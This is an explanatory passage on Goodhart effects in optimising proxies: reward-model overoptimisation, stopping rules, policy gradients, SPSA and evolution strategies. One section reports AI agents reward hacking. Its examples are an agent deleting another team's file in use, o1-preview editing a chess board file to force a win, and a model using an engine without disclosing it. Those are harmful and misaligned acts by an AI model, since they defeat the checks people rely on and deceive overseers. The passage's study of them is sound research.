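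The penalty may not help when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. An answer that the original model gives once in a million times might have a proxy score that is 100 too high. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 1 to the average proxy score but produces a divergence of only 0.08. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion might have a score that is 10,000 too high. Raising its probability to 0.1% adds about 10 to the average score and produces an even smaller divergence, 0.02. The model still gives its old answers 99.9% of the time, so its true performance has hardly changed.

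Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that in such cases the proxy score can rise without limit while the model does no better than the original. When the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty can raise true performance without limit. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found results consistent with light tails. They worry that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

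### A large reward model in the role of the public

Light tails don't rule out overoptimisation, as Gao and colleagues had already shown with reward models. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then gives any new answer a score. Developers use this score as a proxy for what people want. They try to raise it, rather than lower it as they would an error, but the problem is the same. Measuring overoptimisation directly would have meant paying people to judge a huge number of answers, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth.

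The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the large one. They optimised with both best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

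In both cases the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted best were

true gain from best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

true gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's faults offset that rise. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1).

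For best-of-n, the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can be written in numbers of candidates. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it looks like this:

| Candidates | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

The peak is very flat. Going from 147 candidates to 22,000 takes 150 times as much computation and gains nothing. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the curve really has this shape.

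The turning point depended on the quality of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for reward models of every size, but β was smaller for larger models, so the true score peaked later and higher with them. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same loss on new comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

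A larger language model did not overoptimise sooner. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising the divergence during reinforcement learning only had the effect of stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the true score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

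Normal, independent errors can't explain the fall, because they only shrink the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. NeuroChess's mistake with the central queen was similar, because it came from a pattern that was sound in the training games but failed outside them.

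The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, because the large reward model's labels were correct by definition. Real people can prefer an answer that only looks right, so overoptimisation against their judgements could be worse than these curves show.

### Later results on reward models

The problem also occurs in newer methods that drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging which answers were better. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not matter much. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

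Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If developers collect M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, then no method can gain more than

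σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the question, and the data say nothing about any other answer. The most a model can do is pick the best of those 2pM, which is the best-of-100 problem again.

If there are 300,000 comparisons and p is one in 1,000, about 600 of the compared answers suit each question, and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Allowing a divergence above 6.4 can't raise this limit, and it lets the model exploit the proxy's errors more. Doubling the limit on the gain would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

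Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A gain proportional to the square root of ln(M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fitted clearly better than a gain proportional to M or √M. So more human feedback allows harder optimisation, but the returns shrink very quickly. The limit assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, and real rewards may not.

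### How close is close enough?

The safest proxy is one that can never rise while the goal falls. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and show that almost none exist.

In chess, a proxy that counts a draw as 0.3 instead of 0.5, but otherwise matches the true score, still ranks wins, draws and losses correctly.

| Program | True score | Proxy score |
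|---|---|---|
| Always draws | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Wins 40%, loses 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Moving from the first program to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true score. If programs can mix results in any proportion, every other value for the draw allows some change like this. Skalse and colleagues proved the same for rewards in general. When policies can choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or, as Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, if both rank all policies in the same order. The condition is easier to meet when there are only finitely many policies. For example, the faulty proxy would be harmless if the only choices were to win, draw or lose every game.

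A proxy with a low average error can still fail badly when it is optimised hard. Suppose a reward model is perfect except for one worthless answer, which it scores 1 instead of 0. The original language model gives that answer once in 10,000 times, so the reward model's average error on its answers is only 0.0001. A language model that learned to give that answer every time would get the highest possible proxy score and a true score of 0. A low average error is reassuring only if it is smaller than the original model's probability of giving the rarest answer that training could make common. For answers of a few hundred words, those probabilities are so small that no test could sample enough answers to check this.

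A limit on KL divergence does help in this case. Always giving the bad answer requires a divergence of 9.2, so a limit of 2 would prevent that, although the language model could still give the bad answer some of the time.

In practice, people choose a proxy because they notice that it goes together with what they want in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. It counts optimising the proxy as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. A policy that improves the true reward by less than hoped is not reward hacking under this definition.

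The correlation alone guarantees surprisingly little, though. Go back to a proxy with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.73 with the goal, but assume nothing about the shape of the goal. The lowest average gain that best-of-n could then produce is easy to work out:

| Candidates | Average gain if both are normal | Lowest possible average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
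| 14 | 1.24 | below zero |

In the worst case, the goal rises with the proxy over most of the proxy's range but drops sharply at the highest scores. Those scores are rare enough to leave the correlation at 0.73, but a search through 14 candidates finds them often enough to eliminate the gain. Real proxies are rarely this bad, but a developer who relies on a correlation of 0.73 when searching through thousands of candidates is also assuming that the goal doesn't drop sharply at the highest scores.

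### The case for stopping early

Proxies can still be useful despite these problems. The true score rose at first in the reward-model experiments, and with ten candidates even the heavy-tailed proxy gained almost three-quarters as much as a perfect measure. The philosopher Sven Neth is more pessimistic about the long run in *Against Proxy Optimization*, which examines a model where a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter and limited resources force a choice between them.

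In one of Neth's examples, people care about happiness x and beauty y, and the true value is x + y. Resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Suppose they start at x = 3 and y = 3, for a value of 6, and then maximise happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. At first they can use spare resources, so x rises to about 3.6 and the value to 6.6, close to the best possible. After that, they can raise happiness only by reducing beauty. When y reaches 0, x and the total value are both about 4.25, well below the starting value of 6.

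Neth calls a proxy locally valid if raising it also raises the true value near the starting point. The proxy in the example is locally valid, and stopping at the right moment would have captured nearly all of the possible gain. Neth claims only that proxies sometimes help in the short run, and notes that some make things worse immediately. The outcome also depends on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, even fully maximising happiness would raise the true value from 4 to 4.25.

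People can stop training at the right moment if they can tell whether things are getting better or worse, even if they can't tell by how much. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule for when they can't tell but know roughly how far the proxy could be from the true reward. The rule treats each reward as a direction and measures the difference between two rewards as an angle. If the true reward is at most 43 degrees from the proxy, any step less than 47 degrees from the proxy's direction must improve both, since the two angles add up to less than 90. Early in training, the policy can move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later, the limits of what is possible force it to turn away from that direction, and training stops when the angle reaches 47 degrees.

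In the paper's simulated tasks, this rule prevented a decline every time. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of task, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. That is a lot of reward to lose for safety when the proxy is good.

### An accurate proxy that teaches slowly

A reward model can also fail when it ranks answers perfectly but gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy usually produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows mathematically that the speed at which an answer becomes more likely depends on how far its reward is above the policy's current average. When the rewards are nearly equal, the policy barely changes.

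Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair and a bad answer equally often.

| | Good | Fair | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score from reward model A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Score from reward model B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Reward model A ranks all three answers correctly, while B ranks the bad answer above the fair one. But A scores the good answer only 0.01 above its average score, and B scores it 0.63 above its own. With steps of the same size, the first training step on B improves the true reward about 45 times as much as the first on A.

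Larger steps would fix this if A's scores were equally close together on every question. If they are far apart on some questions and close together on others, no single step size suits both. Developers commonly compare reward models by their accuracy on pairs of answers, which doesn't reveal this problem because it ignores the sizes of the gaps between scores.

### How often AI agents cheat

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Its proxy is often an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

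The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with four that appear in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
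|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent met the literal request by deleting a large file that another team was still using.

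The differences between the top models are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true cheating rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance. All of these are capable recent models, so training on automatic checks evidently doesn't have to produce frequent cheating.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan's target is "very close to 0%" because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

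The rates also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 11% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on an earlier set of tasks with built-in shortcuts and found rates between 0% and 13.9%, according to its conference abstract. A rate is therefore useful for comparing models on one test, but we can't use it to tell how often a model will cheat in a real workplace.

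In early 2025, TIME reported on an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. In a losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that the task was to win and "not necessarily to win fairly". It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, which gave it a dominant position and made Stockfish resign. Older models tried such tricks only when the researchers prompted them to. A program that learns by playing normal games can't do this because it can only make legal moves, but an agent with access to the computer has many more ways to produce a recorded win.

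A small test from November 2026 suggests that some of this cheating comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that the test would measure its ability to beat the best chess programs. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves and didn't mention this in its final report. It won 19 games and drew one. Hoang then told Astra that "your own ability" meant what it could work out by its own reasoning. In five further attempts, Astra never used the engine and lost every game.

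## When can the real measure be optimised directly?

Developers can train on the real measure when scoring many attempts takes little time or money and the system already succeeds some of the time. They don't need a formula that links the score to the parameters. If the system's choices or parameters are varied at random, developers can use the scores to estimate which variations helped. These estimates are noisy, so developers usually start with a system that already performs fairly well after training on a proxy.

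### A gradient from game results

Suppose a chess program gives each legal move a probability, then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Its expected score J is still the sum of P(g) × r(g), the probability of each possible game times its result. The parameters affect only P(g), so

gradient of J = sum over all games of r(g) × gradient of P(g)

Nobody can add up that many games. But the gradient of ln P(g) is the gradient of P(g) divided by P(g), so the same sum can take another form:

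gradient of J = sum over all games of P(g) × r(g) × gradient of ln P(g)

Weighting each game by its probability makes this an average over the games the program plays, so a sample of games is enough to estimate it.

P(g) is the product of the probabilities of all the moves, so ln P(g) is a sum with one term per move. The opponent's moves don't depend on the program's parameters, so their terms have a gradient of zero. That leaves

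gradient of J = average over games of [r(g) × sum over the program's own moves of the gradient of ln(probability of the move)]

This method is called the policy gradient. The developer takes the result from the finished game and calculates the rest from the network's own probabilities, so the formula doesn't require a gradient of the rules of chess or of the opponent's behaviour. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) go through the same steps for language models. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that the method also works when the score comes from a robot, a traffic system or a person's preferences.

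Williams (1992) introduced the method, which he called REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He proved that with equal step sizes for all parameters, the average update points along the gradient of the expected reward. The paper includes a version for tasks in which a single reward arrives after several steps, as in chess.

The gradient estimates are right on average, but the estimate from one game is usually far off. Suppose a program makes one choice between move A, which wins 60% of the time, and move B, which wins 50%. It currently plays each half the time. If s is the score that sets the probability of A, the true gradient of the win rate with respect to s is 0.025. The table shows what each kind of game contributes to the estimate.

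| Move and result | Share of games | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, won | 30% | +0.5 | +0.225 |
| A, lost | 20% | 0 | −0.275 |
| B, won | 25% | −0.5 | −0.225 |
| B, lost | 25% | 0 | +0.275 |
| Average | | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.37 | 0.25 |

In the third column, the true value is 0.025, but a single game gives an estimate of 0.5, 0 or −0.5. Nearly half of the wins push the program towards the worse move. Even with only one choice and a large difference between the moves, it takes about 880 games for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

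The last column subtracts a baseline, here the program's average result, before multiplying. A win then counts as 0.45 and a loss as −0.55, so losses also carry information. The average push doesn't change, because the probabilities of the moves always add up to 1, so any push that is the same for every move cancels out. But the number of games needed falls to about 390. Williams proved that any baseline leaves the average unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the move chosen. His analysis gave no way to pick the best one, and a lot of later work on policy gradients is about finding better baselines.

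### What AlphaGo gained from training on wins

AlphaGo is the best-known early case of training a large network on wins. Silver and colleagues started from a network trained to copy expert human moves and had it play earlier versions of itself. After each game, they applied a policy gradient step with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then subtracting a baseline of one half.

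The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the copy, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 Elo points, but the copy resembled some of the opponents the trained network had learned to beat. Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, was a more independent test. It ran 100,000 simulations for each move, and the trained network won 85% of the games without using any search. The best earlier network that only copied human moves had won 11% against Pachi, but it came from another research group, so training on wins may not account for the whole difference.

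Even so, the copy worked better inside the full AlphaGo program, which Silver and colleagues put down to its wider choice of moves. The search rule shows why this could matter. At each step, AlphaGo's search follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average value found so far, and a bonus proportional to

probability from the policy network / (1 + number of visits so far)

Suppose two moves look equally good so far. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the search turns to the second move after one visit to the first. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, it turns to the second only after 96 visits to the first. Such extreme probabilities do little harm when the network plays without search and is usually right, but they leave good alternatives unexamined when it guides a search.

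The training therefore optimised a real win rate, but only for the network playing without search. This was a proxy for the win rate the developers wanted, that of the network with search. Training on full games with search would have removed this gap but taken far more computing time. The network alone chose a move in 3 milliseconds, while AlphaGo took about 5 seconds per move in its test tournament. The training on wins still helped AlphaGo indirectly, because the stronger network's games were better data for the value network.

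### Learning from comparisons alone

A policy gradient requires a program that chooses at random and a network whose probabilities are differentiable. Many chess programs have no such network and don't choose at random, but a developer can randomise their parameters instead.

The program in the earlier example wins 55% of its games when a parameter w is below 0.4 and 61% when it is above. At w = 0.10 the gradient is zero. If the developer adds a random amount to w before each game, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the changed value passes 0.4 in 6.7% of games, so the average win rate is 55.40%. At w = 0.11 it passes 0.4 slightly more often, and the average is 55.44%. The average win rate therefore has a slope where the original has none, and the developer can estimate that slope from game results alone.

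The obvious way to estimate a slope is to change one parameter at a time, which takes two measurements for every parameter. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes a method that needs only two measurements per step, whatever the number of parameters. It is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. For each parameter, it picks +1 or −1 at random. One copy of the system moves every parameter a distance c in the chosen direction, and the other moves every parameter the opposite way. The estimate for each parameter is then

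(score of first copy − score of second copy) / (2 × c × the parameter's +1 or −1)

This works even though one difference in scores has to serve for all the parameters. In any one step, the effects of the other parameters add noise to each estimate, but their signs are random, so they cancel over many steps. Suppose raising the first of two parameters by one unit adds 1 point to the score, and raising the second subtracts 3. If the first copy raises both, the estimate is −2 for each, which has the wrong sign for the first parameter. If it raises the first and lowers the second, the estimates are +4 and −4. Averaging the two steps gives the correct values, +1 and −3.

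Spall reports that under fairly general conditions, SPSA reaches the same accuracy in the same number of steps as the method that changes one parameter at a time. With 1,000 parameters, SPSA would therefore need a thousandth of the measurements. In one application, SPSA found the position of a buried object from electrical readings in about 4 minutes, while the older method would have taken 6 to 7 hours on the same computer.

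Methods that have a true gradient usually need fewer steps. According to Spall, their error after k steps is proportional to 1/√k, compared with 1/∛k for methods that estimate the gradient from scores. Getting ten times closer to the best settings therefore takes 100 times as many steps with a gradient and 1,000 times as many without. Spall recommends using a gradient if a reliable one is easy to get.

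### SPSA in chess programs

*Universal Parameter Optimisation in Games Based on SPSA* recommends SPSA as a general method for tuning game programs, because their developers can't write down a gradient. Stockfish's developers use SPSA when they tune constants with two-game matches. The changes to the constants start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, so that the values settle by the end. The project's contributor guide advises stopping if the values have hardly moved after a few thousand games.

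Ivec and Vojnović (2022), in *Bayesian statistics approach to chess engines optimization*, report that the method has produced many improvements to Stockfish, but that many attempts fail and all of them take a lot of computation. They propose a variant that keeps a best guess for each constant and a measure of its uncertainty, and updates both with Bayes' theorem after every two-game match. As the uncertainty shrinks, each new match moves the guess less, so the step size depends on the evidence instead of a fixed schedule. If match results involved no luck, their formula would reduce to the SPSA update.

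Stockfish's developers have also used SPSA to tune the neural network itself. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859* (2024) records two runs. One adjusted 437 numbers in the network's first layer over 54,000 games, and the other 208 weights in a later layer over 112,000 games. At three minutes per player plus 1.8 seconds per move, that is up to two and a half years of play on one processor core. The combined network then passed its tests with a lead of about 1.2 Elo points.

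The developers had tuned the newest network, but a script mistakenly applied the changes to the previous one, which had a different final layer. The changed network still passed, so the gain was real by the developers' usual standard. But SPSA adjusted only 645 numbers, a tiny part of a network that had already learned from billions of scored boards. For Stockfish, direct training on game results refines a network first trained on the proxy.

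The gains from tuning depend on the conditions of the games. In May 2026, the developers accepted new constants that won both of their tests at very long thinking times, by about 1.4 and 2.4 Elo points. In short games, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) shows the same constants losing about 1.5 points, give or take 1.5. A developer who optimises for winning therefore has to decide how fast the games are, since these constants seem to help in long games and hurt in short ones.

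### Fifty games per setting

Tuning AlphaGo's search was a smaller problem than training a network. The search had 3 to 10 settings, such as how much weight to give the value network, and the developers wanted the combination that won most often. They first tried values for one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018, *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*). Each value took about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

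They switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For any combination of settings, including untried ones, the model predicts a win rate, with a margin of uncertainty. The computer then tests the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best so far. This favours combinations with a high predicted win rate, and also ones so uncertain that they might turn out to be very good. The computer adds the new results to the model and repeats the process for up to a few hundred rounds.

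Each round used only 50 games, so the measured win rate had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to judge a combination from its own result alone. The model can pool the results of neighbouring tests because similar combinations have similar win rates, and the developers gave it the noise level of each result. At 50 games per combination, the 30,000 games of the original plan would cover 600 combinations.

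In two rounds of development before AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, tuning raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. With a better formula for dividing up its thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that used a fixed 30 seconds per move. Among the fast versions that generated training games, four key ones gained between 129 and 300 Elo points. All these figures come from games between versions of AlphaGo, so the gains against other opponents may be smaller.

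Many settings worked best at values far from the ones people had chosen by hand. Because the settings interacted, people could not always find the best combination by changing one or two at a time. The tuning also gave the value network more weight from one version to the next, and the developers eventually dropped quick playouts.

Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because the number of settings was moderate. A network with millions of parameters fails that condition.

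### Random changes to a billion parameters

Evolution strategies apply random changes on a much larger scale. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) sets out the usual form. From the current parameters θ, the computer makes N variants by adding random noise ε to every parameter, with a scale σ, and measures the reward of each variant. It then adjusts the rewards so that their average is zero, and updates

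new θ = old θ + α × average over the variants of (adjusted reward × ε)

where α sets the size of the step. Changes that led to above-average rewards pull the parameters towards them, and changes that led to below-average rewards push them away. The computer only has to run the model, never to work backwards through it, and many machines can test variants at the same time.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use evolution strategies to fine-tune every parameter of language models with billions of parameters. Most researchers had assumed that the method could not work for large models. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes the results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many areas, including mathematical reasoning.

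This is surprising, because the estimates must be very rough. With 100 variants of a model that has a billion parameters, the estimated direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient, even if the rewards involve no luck. A likely explanation is that after pretraining, moving the parameters in most directions hardly changes the reward. The random part of each step then does little harm, while the small useful part adds up. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) supports this indirectly. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned language models with a single pair of variants per step, but the paper finds that pretraining with evolution strategies needs large populations of variants, so the method takes little compute only once a model has learned most of what it needs.

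Evolution strategies can also handle goals that don't break down into separate examples. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model so that its statements about its own knowledge match its actual answers. The reward depends on both the model's answer to a question and its answer to a second question about whether it knows the first. Ordinary training computes a loss for one input at a time, so it gives no gradient for the relation between the two answers. Evolution strategies are convenient here but not the only option, because a policy gradient could in principle treat both answers as one attempt and reward them together.

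### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

Language models generate text by sampling each token from a probability distribution, so the policy gradient applies to them directly. Each token is like a move in a game, and a complete answer is like a whole game. The result is 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The check can be any program, because the formula doesn't use the check's gradient.

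DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this approach widely known. For a first version called R1-Zero, the developers took a pretrained model and, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, rewarded it for solving mathematics and programming problems correctly and for keeping to a set format. The model's success rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek avoided using a learned reward model at this stage because it was concerned that R1-Zero would learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

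The developers used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers each question several times, and the group's average reward is subtracted from the reward for each answer. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as 0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25 before rescaling. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

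### Why a proxy usually comes first

How much a model learns from each attempt therefore depends on how often it already succeeds.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 10 |
| 1 in 3 | 99.8% | 3 |
| 99 in 100 | 15% | 1.01 |

With 1,000 questions and 16 attempts at each, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts learns from about 16 questions, while one that succeeds a third of the time learns from 998. Both generate 16,000 answers, so the first model needs about 60 times as many answers for each question it learns from.

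An untrained model does far worse than the top row. If it picks at random among 50,000 tokens, it will produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10^23 attempts. Next-word training closes this gap because a 1,000-token text supplies about 1,000 labels, whereas an attempt of the same length is only marked right or wrong as a whole. That mark carries at most one bit of information, and only about a hundredth of a bit when the chance of success is 1 in 1,000.

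In games, self-play gives a program opponents near its own strength, so it wins often enough to learn. A beginner that plays the strongest chess program will lose every game and get no signal, but one that plays its own earlier versions will win about half. The opponents improve along with the program, so the success rate stays in the useful range. Mathematics problems do not adjust to the model's ability in this way. Developers can choose easier problems for a weaker model, but someone has to supply problems at every level.

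### Counting several attempts

A developer who can check answers may not care whether the first one is right. If the program can generate ten answers and keep one that passes, the real measure is the chance that at least one of them is correct. For a question with success rate p and k independent attempts, that is

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model answers each of two questions correctly half the time, and another always gets the first right and the second wrong. Both average 50% on a single attempt. Within ten attempts, the first model solves 99.9% of the questions on average, and the second still solves 50%. *Beyond the Best Guess* uses the share of questions solved within several attempts to compare models fine-tuned by evolution strategies with models trained by reinforcement learning, and presents evolution strategies as a way to solve a wider range of problems.

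The same quantity can serve as the training objective. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient for p multiplied by

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

because an extra success changes the outcome only if the other k − 1 attempts fail. With ten attempts, a question that the model gets right 5% of the time has a multiplier of 6.3. At 50%, the multiplier is 0.02. Training then concentrates on hard questions and nearly ignores those the model can already solve now and then.

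Rewarding a model for getting at least one of ten attempts right suits a developer who will check all ten answers, but not a user who reads only one, because a 50% success rate is poor on a single attempt. It also provides no training signal when all ten attempts fail. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99% of sets of ten attempts contain no correct answer.

### The proxies that remain

A reward for correct answers measures whether the checker accepts an answer. A program that compares only the final number with the right one will also reward a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches that number. Code can pass a set of tests and still fail on cases they don't cover, and an agent may be able to change the tests.

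A faulty checker does more harm when the model starts out weak. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Wrong answers then receive only 2% of the rewards if the model is right a third of the time, but 91% if it is right once in 1,000 attempts. Pretraining on next-word loss makes correct answers frequent enough to outnumber the checker's errors, which is another reason to start with the proxy. Wrong answers can still come to receive most of the rewards later if the model finds a kind that the checker always accepts.

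In games, the rules determine who won, so success can be checked almost perfectly. The choice of opponents is the weak point, because a program trained against earlier versions of itself may learn to beat only those versions.

Developers also select the tasks. They reward contest problems and programming exercises because a computer can mark them, and hope that the skill will carry over to work that cannot be marked automatically. No program can reliably judge whether a summary of a dispute is fair or a letter to a grieving friend is kind, so for such tasks developers have to go back to people's judgements or to a reward model that imitates them.
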